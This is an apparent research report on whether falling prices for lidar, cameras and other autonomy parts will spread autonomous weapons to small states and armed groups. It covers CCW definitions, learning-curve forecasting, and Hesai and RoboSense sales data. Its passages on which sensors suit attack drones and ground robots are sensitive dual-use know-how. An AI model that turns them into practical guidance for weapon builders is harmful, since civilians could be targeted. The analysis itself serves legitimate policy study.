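# Falling Component Prices and the Spread of Autonomous Weapons

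## Why part prices matter for autonomous weapons, and how prices are forecast

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It needs sensors, processors and batteries to perceive, decide and move without a pilot. These autonomy components come mainly from industries that supply cars, phones and robots, and most have become much cheaper. They are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

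Many people worry that autonomous weapons will spread to small states and to armed groups (organized non-state forces such as insurgents, militias, terrorists and criminal gangs). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, shares this worry. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says that experience with other weapons suggests states and non-state armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons built to target people. The paper doesn't say when this might happen, but prices are one way to estimate a date. Engineers and economists have measured since the 1930s how fast manufactured goods get cheaper, and if the price of a part follows a steady trend, one can estimate when a buyer with a given budget will be able to afford it.

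### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and final-approach guidance

The core definition of an autonomous weapon is fairly settled. The ICRC (2026) uses the term for systems that can "select and engage one or more targets" without further human intervention after activation. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description of a target, which lawyers call a target profile, so its user cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will hit, or when, or where. The official definitions that Sari (2026) compares, including one from the US Department of Defense, define the term by the same two verbs, select and engage.

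States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked on a text there. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. Lawyers may still differ over what states agreed to. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

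A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, because a person watches the camera feed and decides what to hit. The most common example in recent wars is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small drone that a pilot flies by watching its camera feed, often on a one-way attack. Final-approach guidance is harder to classify. This software steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen, which is useful when jamming or terrain cuts the radio link just before impact. The drone flies itself for some seconds, but final-approach guidance alone does not make it an autonomous weapon, because the software does not select the target.

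Shortly before the experts adopted their report, the chair put two readings of the text on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. First, the text covers systems according to what they can do, regardless of what they were designed for. Second, a weapon counts as autonomous if it receives only a class of targets and works out for itself which objects in that class to attack. A system is in a different position if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation.

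On that reading, final-approach guidance falls outside the definition as long as the pilot picks the target. But under the capability test, a drone whose software could also search an area and choose a target itself would seem to count, even if its crews only ever used it to finish attacks they had begun. Both kinds of drone use much the same hardware. A camera and processor good enough to hold on to a chosen vehicle may also be good enough to find one. Part prices can therefore indicate when a buyer can afford the hardware for autonomy, but not whether a given weapon is autonomous.

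Four kinds of component matter here: lidar, cameras, onboard processors, and batteries. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and a machine combines many such measurements into a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. Cameras supply the images in which software recognizes objects. Ordinary cameras use visible light, while thermal cameras detect heat and so work in the dark. Onboard processors run this software on the machine itself, without a radio link to a computer elsewhere. Batteries power small drones and limit how far and how long they can fly and how much they can carry. An autonomous weapon doesn't need all four, and a small drone can often do without lidar.

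### The argument from cheap parts to spread

The argument for expecting falling prices to spread autonomous weapons has three steps: civilian demand lowers the price of parts, cheaper parts make autonomy affordable, and autonomous weapons spread as they become affordable.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made a related argument, drawing on an Oxford workshop of specialists in AI safety, drones and counterterrorism. It argued that AI may lower the cost of attacks by doing work that ordinarily takes human labor, intelligence and expertise, and that this would naturally widen the set of people able to carry out a given attack. Its examples included drones and autonomous weapons. That argument is about labor, while the argument from part prices is about hardware. If software replaces a trained pilot, an attack gets cheaper even if the drone's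 parts cost the same as before, so either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

Each step in this argument could be wrong. Part prices may be falling for reasons other than civilian demand. If the cause is general technical progress, prices would keep falling even if car sales stalled. If it is a price war or a subsidy, they could stop falling or rise. Civilian buyers may also want parts that don't suit weapons. A carmaker can use a sensor that is too heavy for a small drone, so years of falling prices for heavy sensors would do little for drone makers.

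Cheap parts may also fail to make autonomy affordable. If a component accounts for a tenth of a weapon's price, halving the component's price cuts the total by only 5 percent. The rest of the money goes on the airframe, munition, software and testing, and software that works reliably in battle may be scarce even if the chip it runs on is cheap. Buyers also gain little from autonomy where remote pilots are plentiful and radio links hold.

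Even when autonomous weapons are affordable, the main obstacle to their spread is a lack of adoption capacity, which is the money, skills and organization a buyer needs to turn a technology into military capability. Export controls may be another obstacle, but their usefulness depends partly on foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer can get a comparable product from a country that does not restrict it. A buyer may also be able to afford an autonomous weapon but not want one, because it is unreliable or because something simpler is enough.

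Part prices affect decisions to buy through the price threshold, the price at which a given buyer can afford a component or system in useful numbers. This threshold varies by buyer. An army that wants a hundred thousand drones a year may have a lower threshold per drone than a small group that wants twenty, even though the army is far richer.

### Learning curves and the time to a threshold

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. He proposed that the cost of a given model falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists call this the learning curve, the experience curve or Wright's law, and they have since found it in a great many products. In symbols,

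P = P1 · x^(-b)

where x is the number of units made to date, P1 is the price of the first unit, P is the price of the latest one, and b measures how steeply the price falls. Wright's law strictly concerns cost, but forecasters often have only prices to work with. Doubling x multiplies P by 2^(-b), no matter how large x already is. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, is therefore

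learning rate = 1 − 2^(-b)

An exponent b of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20 percent. Engineers use both formulas even for goods not yet in serial production. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies them to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

The main rival is Moore's law in its general form. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling on a regular schedule. Forecasters have since stretched his name to cover any product whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

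P(t) = P0 · e^(-μt)

Here P0 is the price today, t is time in years, and μ is the yearly rate of decline. The formula does not include production.

Wright's law and Moore's law are different theories, but they often give the same numbers. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, so that x = x0 · e^(rt), Wright's formula gives a price of P1 · x0^(-b) · e^(-brt), which is Moore's law with μ = b · r. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked this on 41 years of solar panel prices. Multiplying the learning exponent by the growth rate of cumulative production gave a yearly decline in log price of 0.1209, close to the 0.1213 measured directly from the prices.

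The time to a price threshold follows from Wright's law in two steps. Let P0 be today's price, T the threshold and L the learning rate. After n doublings the price is P0 · (1 − L)^n. Setting this equal to T and solving for n gives

n = ln(P0 / T) / −ln(1 − L)

and the time needed is n multiplied by the number of years that cumulative production takes to double.

Consider a part that costs $1,000 today, a buyer whose threshold is $250, and a learning rate of 20 percent. The price has to fall by a factor of four. Since ln 4 is 1.386 and −ln 0.8 is 0.223, this takes about 6.2 doublings. If cumulative output doubles every year, the part reaches the threshold in about 6 years, and if it doubles every two years, in about 12. The answer is quite sensitive to the learning rate:

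| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Years if output doubles yearly | Years if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.2 | 13 | 26 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 4 | 8 |

Doublings take longer as a product matures. In the example, 6.2 doublings mean that cumulative output has to grow to about 74 times its current level. A young product with fast-growing sales can do this in a few years, but an industry that has made 100,000 units and continues to make 100,000 a year would need about 73 years. The growth of the civilian market can therefore matter as much to the forecast as the learning rate.

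### How quickly the forecasts go wrong

A single date hides a good deal of uncertainty, which the 2017 study gives a way to measure. Lafond and colleagues assembled yearly records for 51 products and technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. Many are chemicals, and the others include energy technologies, electronics, consumer durables and a few foods, such as milk and beer. The researchers tested each law by hindcasting. For every starting year the records allowed, they fitted the law to the six years of data up to that point, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

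In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast, on a logarithmic scale, is

K² · (h + h²/m)

where h is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the trend, and K is the size of the ordinary year-to-year noise. The h comes from new shocks, which pile up as the years pass. The h²/m comes from having misjudged the slope of the trend at the outset, a mistake that grows with every further year of extrapolation. With m equal to 5, the typical error ten years out is five times the typical error one year out. A longer record helps: fitting the trend to twenty yearly changes instead of five halves the squared error at ten years.

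If the price of the $1,000 part is as noisy as the solar panel series (0.145, or about 15 percent a year) and the forecaster has only six years of prices, the formula gives about a two in three chance that a price forecast to be $250 in six years will actually be between $150 and $420. For a forecast of $250 in twelve years, the range is about $100 to $630. The equivalent margin in time is a little over two years either way for the six-year forecast and about eight years either way for the twelve-year one. The twelve-year forecast is close to useless for planning for a particular year, but it can still separate "probably within two decades" from "probably not in our lifetimes".

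Electronics prices may well be even harder to forecast. In the same dataset, the noise was 0.23 for laser diodes and 0.38 for memory chips, but below 0.1 for most of the chemicals. Laser diodes and memory chips are more similar to lidar and onboard computing than solar panels are. Learning rates also varied widely. The study's estimates convert to about 5 percent for wind turbines, 17 percent for laser diodes, 23 percent for solar panels and 38 percent for memory chips. Many forecasts assume 20 percent, a figure that goes back to early studies of aircraft and similar goods. Lafond and colleagues think those examples almost surely reflect a biased sample.

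Wright's law beat Moore's law in the hindcasts, but only slightly. Their errors tended to be similar in direction and size. Wright's law looked a little better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts to judge by. The result is also weaker evidence for Wright's law than it looks, because the test used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess. In an earlier test, which the study cites, Alberth found Wright's law vastly superior, but the 2017 results agree with those of another large comparison, by Nagy and colleagues.

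Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tie because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. Where production grows by about 10 percent a year, the growth of the running total fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth of production itself. The total then follows a nearly smooth exponential curve, which makes the two laws effectively the same formula. Telling them apart requires a product whose output rose and fell sharply.

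The study's products also come from published work on learning curves, and Lafond and colleagues kept only those with growing output and a significant rate of improvement. A part that never got much cheaper is unlikely to be among them. Choosing to study lidar or batteries because their prices have dropped is the same kind of selection.

### Separating learning from the passage of time

If output keeps growing at its usual rate, Wright's law and Moore's law predict nearly the same date for when a part will become cheap. The choice between them matters a great deal if that growth rate changes. For example, a slump in car production would delay the arrival of cheap sensors under Wright's law but not under Moore's law.

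Ordinary market data are bad at answering this, and not only because production grows so smoothly. Causation also runs backwards, since a product that gets cheaper sells more. A model by the economist William Nordhaus gives the size of the resulting error. Suppose cost falls by a rate a each year regardless of production, demand would grow at a rate d even at constant prices, and each 1 percent cut in price raises demand by ε percent. Someone who fits a plain learning curve will then measure not the true exponent b but

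(a + b·d) / (a·ε + d)

If the true b is 0.2 (a learning rate of 13 percent), a is 5 percent a year, d is 10 percent a year and ε is 1, the measured exponent is 0.47, an apparent learning rate of 28 percent. The estimate is too high because it includes progress that would have happened anyway.

War production offers a way around both problems. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines US military production in the Second World War, when demand depended largely on military need rather than price. Orders rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production no longer rose steadily with time. The paper's opening example is Ford's M-20 armored car. Production started in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped dramatically by the following spring, but the labor needed per car continued to fall more or less throughout.

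The researchers had three sets of data. One contained monthly labor hours per unit for aircraft, ships and Ford vehicles. Another paired early and late unit costs for 523 military products, using a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The last held price indices for War Department contracts. For each they estimated the effect of cumulative production, first ignoring time and then allowing for a steady downward trend that had nothing to do with production. Converted into learning rates, the results are as follows:

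| Data | Number of series | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 152 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 10 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

So learning from production does lower costs, but it explains perhaps half of the decline. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the version published in the Journal of Economic History, also concludes that production experience and outside technical progress contributed roughly equally.

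The three datasets differ in how strongly they support an effect of experience. For labor hours, the effect holds in every check Lafond and colleagues tried. For contract prices, it is not statistically significant once they allow for time, and it disappears when they allow a separate trend for each branch of the War Department. The split between experience and time also depends on estimates of how much each industry had produced before the war, although the share due to time stays below about 70 percent under any plausible assumption. They also report that the effect of experience varied widely between products. Wartime factories mass-produced fairly fixed designs, whereas makers of sensors and chips constantly bring out new ones, so an even split is only a reasonable starting guess for such parts.

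In the worked example, the $1,000 part gets 20 percent cheaper each year while cumulative output doubles yearly, so it reaches $250 in about 6 years. Suppose, as a guess, that half of the decline, on the logarithmic scale, comes from the passage of time. If growth then slows so that output doubles only every two years, the part reaches $250 in about 8 years, rather than the 12 that a pure learning curve predicts. Even if cumulative output hardly grew, the part would reach $250 in about 12 years. A slump in the civilian market would therefore delay cheap parts but not prevent them, provided that the outside progress continued.

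### Price is not cost

Wright's law concerns the cost of making a product, but outsiders can usually observe only its price. Lafond and colleagues would have preferred unit costs for their 51 technologies but often had to use prices. They warn that this biases the results whenever prices and costs change at different rates, as typically happens when firms set prices with future learning in mind. In the wartime data, the gap between prices and costs was narrower than usual because the US government renegotiated its contracts after the fact and let firms keep a profit of typically 5 to 13 percent, a control that makers of car sensors don't face.

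Changes in profit margins are the most obvious source of error in forecasting from past prices. Suppose a part costs $800 to make and sells for $1,000. Over one doubling of output, the cost falls by 20 percent, to $640, and a new competitor forces the maker to sell at cost. The price has dropped by 36 percent. A forecaster who mistakes this for the learning rate will expect the price to reach $250 after about two more doublings, but at the true rate of 20 percent it will take more than four. Once the margin is gone, the price will fall more slowly because only the cost is still falling.

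Subsidies and overcapacity can push prices below cost. If a government covers part of a factory's costs, the factory can sell for less than it spends until the budget runs out. A maker with idle production lines may accept any price that covers materials and wages, since idle lines earn nothing. In both cases the price can rise again, when the subsidy ends or when weaker firms close and the survivors regain some power over prices. Solar panels have shown some of these effects, and the 2017 study cites research that attributes large swings around the solar learning curve to industrial dynamics and international trade.

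Price, however, is the right measure of who can afford a weapon. If a maker sells batteries at a loss, an armed group can still buy them at the low price. The maker's costs help predict whether that price will last and how much further it can fall. A weapon that becomes affordable only because of a price war may not stay affordable, although buyers keep any parts they bought in the meantime.

Changes in product mix can also mislead, by lowering the published figure when no price has changed. Companies seldom disclose what each customer pays, so analysts use the average selling price, which is a maker's revenue from a product divided by the units sold. Suppose a firm sells 10,000 sensors at $1,000 each. The next year it sells another 10,000 at the same price, along with 40,000 units of a simpler model at $200. Its average selling price falls 64 percent, from $1,000 to $360. A weapon maker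 that can use the simpler model pays only $200 per sensor, while one that needs the better model still pays $1,000. To work out which price applies, analysts need the prices of individual models and some knowledge of what each model can do.

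## Lidar prices

Lidar has fallen in price the fastest of the four components. The best-known early units cost about $75,000, and the average unit from the largest maker now sells for about $200.

A lidar works out distance from the delay between a laser pulse and its reflection:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

The calculation divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. The reflection from an object 200 metres away arrives after about 1.3 millionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the result by 15 centimetres. The device also records the direction of each pulse, so every reflection gives one point in three dimensions. A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from the image. Current lidar models collect up to several million points a second, which together form a point cloud. The point cloud shows only where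 things are and what shape they have, so software still has to identify them.

### From hand-built units to chips

Velodyne, a Californian company, released a $75,000 lidar unit in 2007 with 64 lasers on a head that spun several times a second. Each laser and detector was a separate component that workers had to mount and align. The customers were mostly research teams and developers of driverless cars, who bought small numbers.

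Chips removed most of that work. Hesai's *2025 Annual Report* describes how the Shanghai company, now the largest lidar maker, began merging hundreds or even thousands of separate components into one or a few chips in 2020. Most of its car lidars no longer spin as a whole, because the chips scan up and down by switching the lasers on and off while a small rotating mirror sweeps the beam from side to side. Hesai says one laser-and-detector channel cost less than a twentieth as much in 2023 as in 2016. Its newer long-range unit for driverless taxis has 66 percent fewer components than the old one and takes nearly 95 percent less time in the key production steps, with the same number of channels and the same range. These are the company's own claims, but its accounts support them.

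### The price record

Hesai publishes its shipments and revenue, so anyone can work out its average selling price. The figures below are in renminbi (RMB), at about 6.7 to the dollar in late 2026.

| Period | Lidars shipped | Lidar revenue (RMB million) | Revenue per lidar (RMB) | Total shipped to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 4,200 | under 416 | under 99,000 | 7,000 |
| 2021 | about 14,000 | under 721 | under 52,000 | 21,000 |
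| 2022 | 80,462 | 1,122 | 13,900 | 102,000 |
| 2023 | 222,116 | 1,735 | 7,800 | 324,000 |
| 2024 | 501,889 | 1,947 | 3,880 | 826,000 |
| 2025 | 1,620,406 | 2,983 | 1,840 | 2,446,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 471,723 | 681 | 1,440 | 2,918,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 628,275 | about 815 | about 1,300 | 3,546,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 729,673 | 978 | 1,340 | 4,276,000 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The 2020 and 2021 revenue covers the whole company, including services and gas sensors, so the true lidar price was somewhat lower. The revenue for 2022 to 2024 comes from Hesai's audited accounts, which report lidar separately. The 2025 figure, from Hesai's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, includes a few other products, which made up about 1 percent of product sales in 2024. The last row comes from Hesai's third-quarter stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*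 (2026).

Hesai's lidars sold for an estimated average of RMB 1,297 each in the second quarter of 2026. Hesai (2026) reported total revenue of RMB 860.8 million, or RMB 1,370 per lidar shipped, but that total includes the company's first sales of motorized joints for robots. In the third quarter, its new businesses, mainly these joints, brought in RMB 90.5 million, and it shipped 23,405 joint modules. At the same revenue per module, the roughly 11,900 modules shipped in the second quarter would have brought in RMB 46 million, leaving about RMB 815 million for lidar. The average lidar price cannot have been much above RMB 1,355, because Hesai says the new businesses had brought in more than RMB 100 million by the end of September, and they brought in nothing in the first quarter.

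The average price stopped falling between the second and third quarters, and may have risen by about 3 percent. It was still 26 percent lower than in the third quarter of 2025, when it was RMB 1,802. One flat quarter is weak evidence of a lasting pause, especially because the product mix changed a great deal. Robots accounted for 23 percent of Hesai's lidars in the second quarter but only 13 percent in the third.

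### The learning rate

The clean lidar figures start in 2022. From then until the third quarter of 2026, the price fell from RMB 13,947 to RMB 1,340 and cumulative shipments rose from about 102,000 to 4,276,000:

doublings = log2(4,276,000 / 102,000) = 5.4

price ratio = 1,340 / 13,947 = 0.096

price ratio per doubling = 0.096^(1/5.4) = 0.65

This is a learning rate of about 35 percent. Counting shipments to the middle of each period instead of the end lowers it to 32 percent. Either way, lidar is closer to memory chips (38 percent in the study by Lafond and colleagues) than to solar panels (23 percent).

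Hesai's prices also fit a model in which they fall by a steady 43 percent a year, regardless of output. The company's output grew so fast and steadily that its figures cannot be used to separate the effect of production experience from that of time. The figures also cover only one company, which surely learned from its rivals and suppliers as well as from its own factory.

The bigger worry is product mix. In 2020 Hesai sold mostly large spinning units to developers of driverless cars, but by 2022 most of its lidars went to carmakers for driver assistance. Much of the price drop from nearly RMB 99,000 to RMB 14,000 between 2020 and 2022 must reflect this change of customer, which is a good reason to leave those years out of the estimate. The shift continued for a while. For example, Hesai's North American revenue fell from RMB 748 million in 2023 to RMB 281 million in 2024, while its revenue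 in mainland China rose by more than half.

Since 2024, the shift has gone the other way. Hesai reports its lidars in two classes, one for driver assistance in cars and one for robots, which includes driverless taxis. Robot lidars, which are more expensive, rose from 9 percent of its units in 2024 to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026. *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026) reports that, according to Hesai's finance chief, robot lidars and the new businesses together brought in more than half of third-quarter revenue. As a rough estimate, if the share was exactly half, robot lidars averaged RMB 4,840 (about $720) and car lidars RMB 837 (about $125). Because the share was more than half, the actual average for car lidars was lower.

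With the 2024 mix of cars and robots, those prices would average about RMB 1,200 rather than RMB 1,340. The average has therefore fallen less than it would have if robot sales had not grown.

Car lidar on its own gives a similar learning rate. Hesai's chief executive said in late 2024 that the price of its main car lidar would halve the following year, to under $200, which implies that the older model cost around $400. By the third quarter of 2026, the average car lidar cost $125 or less. Hesai had by then shipped at least 3.3 million of them, up from at least 456,000 by the end of 2024. That is at most 2.9 doublings, which gives a learning rate of 33 percent or more. The cheaper model has a longer range than its predecessor, detecting dark objects at 230 metres rather than a little over 200. But the average price includes short-range units for blind spots, which are probably cheaper, so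 some of the fall may reflect a shift to simpler devices.

### A check against RoboSense

RoboSense, a Shenzhen company and Hesai's main listed rival, provides independent data on prices. It sold about 912,000 lidars in 2025, up 67.6 percent from an implied 544,000 in 2024 (RoboSense, 2026). It sold another 719,200 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Its product revenue per unit fell from RMB 2,702 in the first half of 2025 to RMB 1,332 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure is very close to Hesai's, but RoboSense's price halved in a single year.

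RoboSense attributes nearly all of its revenue growth in that half-year to robots. Its car lidar revenue must therefore have stayed roughly flat while unit sales rose by 98 percent, so the price of a car lidar also roughly halved.

| Series | Fall in price or cost | Doublings | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesai, all lidars, 2022 to third quarter 2026 | 90% | 5.4 | 35% |
| Hesai, cost per unit, 2022 to 2025 | 88% | 4.6 | 37% |
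| Hesai, car lidars, 2024 to third quarter 2026 | about 69% | at most 2.9 | at least 33% |
| RoboSense, all lidars, first half 2025 to first half 2026 | 51% | at most 1.4 | at least 39% |
| RoboSense, car lidars, same period | about 50% | at most 1.1 | about 46% or more |

The RoboSense rows exclude the company's sales before 2024, which overstates the number of doublings and so understates the price decline per doubling. They also cover only one year, which is too short to establish a trend. A fall of 46 percent per doubling is hard to attribute to experience alone and looks more like the result of fierce competition.

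RoboSense's prices kept falling in the third quarter. 凤凰网's *速腾聚创销量暴增210%毛利率却只剩3.7%* (2026) puts its product revenue at RMB 615 million on about 575,500 units, or RMB 1,069 each, about 20 percent less than in the second quarter. Robots accounted for one in four units in both quarters, so a shift between cars and robots cannot explain the drop. RoboSense's decline suggests that Hesai's prices were flat for the quarter because of which products it sold.

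### Whether the fall will last

Hesai sells its lidars above cost. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was 39 percent in 2022, 42 percent in 2025 and 41 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Its cost of revenue per lidar shipped fell from about RMB 9,080 in 2022 to about RMB 1,090 in 2025, at least as fast as prices. The lidar business made an operating profit of RMB 145 million in the third quarter of 2026. Government grants came to RMB 71 million in 2024, about 3 percent of revenue, so subsidies explain little of the fall in prices.

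RoboSense is in a weaker position. Its gross margin fell from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 21.8 percent in the first half of 2026, which it attributes to lower selling prices and more expensive materials. In the third quarter the margin fell to 3.7 percent, mostly because RoboSense set aside about RMB 119 million to replace lidars in one carmaker's vehicles. 凤凰网 calculates that the margin would have been about 21.3 percent without that charge. RoboSense made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2025 but has lost money in every quarter since. Still, its cost per unit fell by 49 percent between the two half-years, almost as much as its price, so lower costs account for most of the price decline.

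A price war could push prices down before it pushed them up. Hesai spends about RMB 790 to make each lidar, judging by its overall margin, so it has room to cut prices. If weaker firms then closed, the survivors could charge more. The research firm Gasgoo found that Hesai already had 43 percent of the Chinese market for main car lidars in September 2026, and in June its share was twice that of the next-largest maker. This concentration also makes the price depend on Chinese supply, and buyers whose governments restrict Chinese parts may never get that price.

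Material costs are another reason to be cautious about forecasting lidar prices from a learning curve. RoboSense says demand from the AI industry has made components scarcer and more expensive, and a curve fitted to years when chips were cheap would not account for that.

Growth in output matters most over the next few years. In March 2026 Hesai expected to ship 3 to 3.5 million lidars during the year, but it had shipped only 1.83 million by the end of September. Even if all its forecast revenue for the fourth quarter came from lidar, that would mean about 860,000 more at the third-quarter price, too few to reach 3 million. Its finance chief says several carmakers cut their sales targets. RoboSense is more hopeful and expects to sell more than a million lidars in the fourth quarter alone, 白 (2026) reports in *速腾聚创前三季度机器人激光雷达销量增长423%*.

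If Hesai keeps shipping 730,000 lidars a quarter, its average price would halve again, to about $100, in three years at a learning rate of 35 percent, or in about eleven years at 20 percent. The eleven-year estimate may be too long, since Hesai has orders for more than 10 million lidars for robotic lawn mowers and is still expanding its factories. But the recent price falls of 50 percent a year at both firms probably cannot continue for long, because cumulative output can no longer triple in a year.

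### How much lidar matters for weapons

Velodyne developed its spinning lidar sensor for the driverless-vehicle races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. DARPA held the races because the Pentagon wanted supply vehicles that could cross dangerous ground without a driver.

Lidar is still most useful to armed forces on ground vehicles. A truck or robot moving across country has to tell a ditch from a shadow and a rock from a bush, and lidar helps by measuring distance directly. The US Army has tested self-driving supply trucks that use lidar for this. Armies also use lidar to make maps. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army's BuckEye program flew lidar and cameras over towns and roads to produce detailed terrain models.

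A third use is navigation without satellites. A machine that builds a point cloud as it moves can work out its position by comparing each new scan with the last. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, drones and walking robots explored tunnels and caves this way, mostly with lidar. The same ability would help a drone search a building, where satellite signals are weak and the walls are close.

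In all these cases lidar mainly helps a machine move, so cheap lidar improves a weapon's mobility more than its selection of targets. Lidar can also help recognize a target, especially a vehicle with a distinctive shape, but cameras capture more of the detail that distinguishes one kind of object from another.

Most cheap attack drones don't use lidar. FPV pilots and final-approach guidance typically rely on the camera image and need no three-dimensional map. Larger one-way attack drones that fly hundreds of kilometres generally navigate by satellite signals and motion sensors, at heights with few obstacles.

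Lidar would also be a burden on a small drone. One of Hesai's newest long-range car units weighs 600 grams and draws 11 watts, which matters little in a car but a lot on a drone that must also lift a battery and a warhead. A $125 sensor would add substantially to the price of an FPV drone, which costs a few hundred dollars and which its user expects to destroy on its first flight. Unlike a camera, lidar also emits light that a suitably equipped enemy can detect.

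Lidar could become more common on small drones. Demand for it in robotic lawn mowers and other small robots is leading manufacturers to make smaller, lighter units than cars require, and a few recent consumer camera drones carry a small forward-facing lidar to avoid obstacles in the dark. Lidar might be worth the extra cost on drones that have to fly through woods or buildings under heavy jamming. However, these drones have to carry a camera anyway, and it can do much of the same work.

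Hesai's commercial links provide little evidence about the use of lidar in weapons. In its annual report, the company describes its lidars as equipment for cars, driverless taxis, delivery robots, warehouses and lawn mowers. The US Defense Department lists Hesai as a Chinese military company, but that listing, which Hesai was still fighting in court in March 2026, is not evidence that any weapon carries a Hesai lidar.

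The steepest price fall therefore matters least for the cheapest weapons. It matters more for ground robots, but most of the saving there has already happened. A $75,000 lidar could easily have cost more than the rest of a small robot, while even Hesai's robot-class units now average about $720. Halving that price would save a buyer a few hundred dollars on a machine that costs thousands.

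## Camera prices: visible light and thermal

Nearly every small drone carries a camera, so camera prices matter more for cheap weapons than lidar prices do. An ordinary camera good enough for a drone has cost about $10 or less since 2010. Thermal cameras cost thousands of dollars until about 2014 and still cost far more than ordinary ones, and governments have long restricted their export.

### How phones made image sensors cheap

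An image sensor is a chip covered with cells, or pixels, that each turn light into an electrical signal. Early digital cameras mostly used a type of sensor that needed its own production process. In the 1990s engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed a practical alternative, the CMOS sensor, which ordinary chip factories can make. Phones with built-in cameras went on sale in Japan in 2000, and about a decade later phone makers were buying sensors by the billion.

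Volume matters so much because a chip factory has huge fixed costs and processes whole wafers at a time. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for more than 3,000 sensors of 20 square millimetres each. If the finished wafer costs $3,000, each sensor costs about a dollar before packaging and testing. Smaller pixels also lower the cost per sensor, because halving a pixel's width at the same resolution cuts the chip's area by three quarters, so roughly four times as many chips fit on a wafer.

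In 2022 the research firm IC Insights expected makers to sell 6.1 billion CMOS sensors that year for $18.6 billion, or about $3 each. That average covers everything from laptop webcams to professional cameras. A better guide to what one good small camera costs comes from iSuppli, a firm (later part of IHS Markit) that took phones apart and estimated what each part had cost the maker. Its figures for Apple's phones include the lens and housing as well as the sensor:

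| Year | Cameras | Estimated cost | Cost per megapixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | one, 3 megapixels | $9.55 | $3.18 |
| 2010 | main camera only, 5 megapixels | $9.75 | $1.95 |
| 2012 | two, 8 and 1.2 megapixels | $18.00 | $1.96 |
| 2016 | two, 12 and 7 megapixels | $19.90 | $1.05 |

These are estimates, and a small buyer would have paid more than Apple did. But judging by them, price stopped being an obstacle around 2010. That year the French company Parrot began selling a toy drone with two cameras for $299, so the cameras can only have been a small part of its cost. Making a piloted drone autonomous adds even less to the cost of cameras, because the drone already has one. Replacing the pilot with software may require a better camera, but not a new kind of sensor.

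### Better cameras at the same price

From 2012 to 2016, the cost of a pair of cameras rose by 11 percent, while the cost per megapixel nearly halved. The price column above does not show this improvement because phone makers kept paying about the same price and asked for better cameras each year.

Megapixel counts also don't capture other improvements in sensors. Sensors became more sensitive in dim light and better at handling scenes with both bright sun and deep shadow, which matters for a machine that has to fly at dusk or out of a tunnel. TechInsights' *2026 Sensor Outlook Report* describes an industry still competing to improve sensors, with resolutions of 200 megapixels or more and pixels built in stacked layers.

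With the same lens angle, a sensor with four times as many pixels puts twice as many across the width of a distant truck, so software can in principle recognize the truck from twice as far away. Haze, the lens and the processor limit this gain, and processing four times as many pixels takes far more computing. Still, a learning curve fitted to camera prices after 2010 would show almost no progress, even though cameras became much more useful to autonomous machines in those years.

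### Why thermal cameras stayed expensive

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and a thermal camera turns differences in that radiation into a picture, often through smoke. The most sensitive detectors have to be kept very cold, and the cooling equipment makes the camera heavy and expensive, so small drones usually carry uncooled detectors.

The Chinese manufacturer Raytron (睿创微纳) explains how uncooled thermal detectors work in its draft stock-market prospectus, *招股说明书（申报稿）* (2019). Each pixel has a heat-sensitive film, often of vanadium oxide, on top of a readout circuit. Infrared radiation warms the film, which changes its electrical resistance, and the circuit measures the change. The effect is so faint that the detector has to be kept in a vacuum. Uncooled detectors are less sensitive and have a shorter range than cooled ones, but Raytron considers them adequate for ordinary military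 needs.

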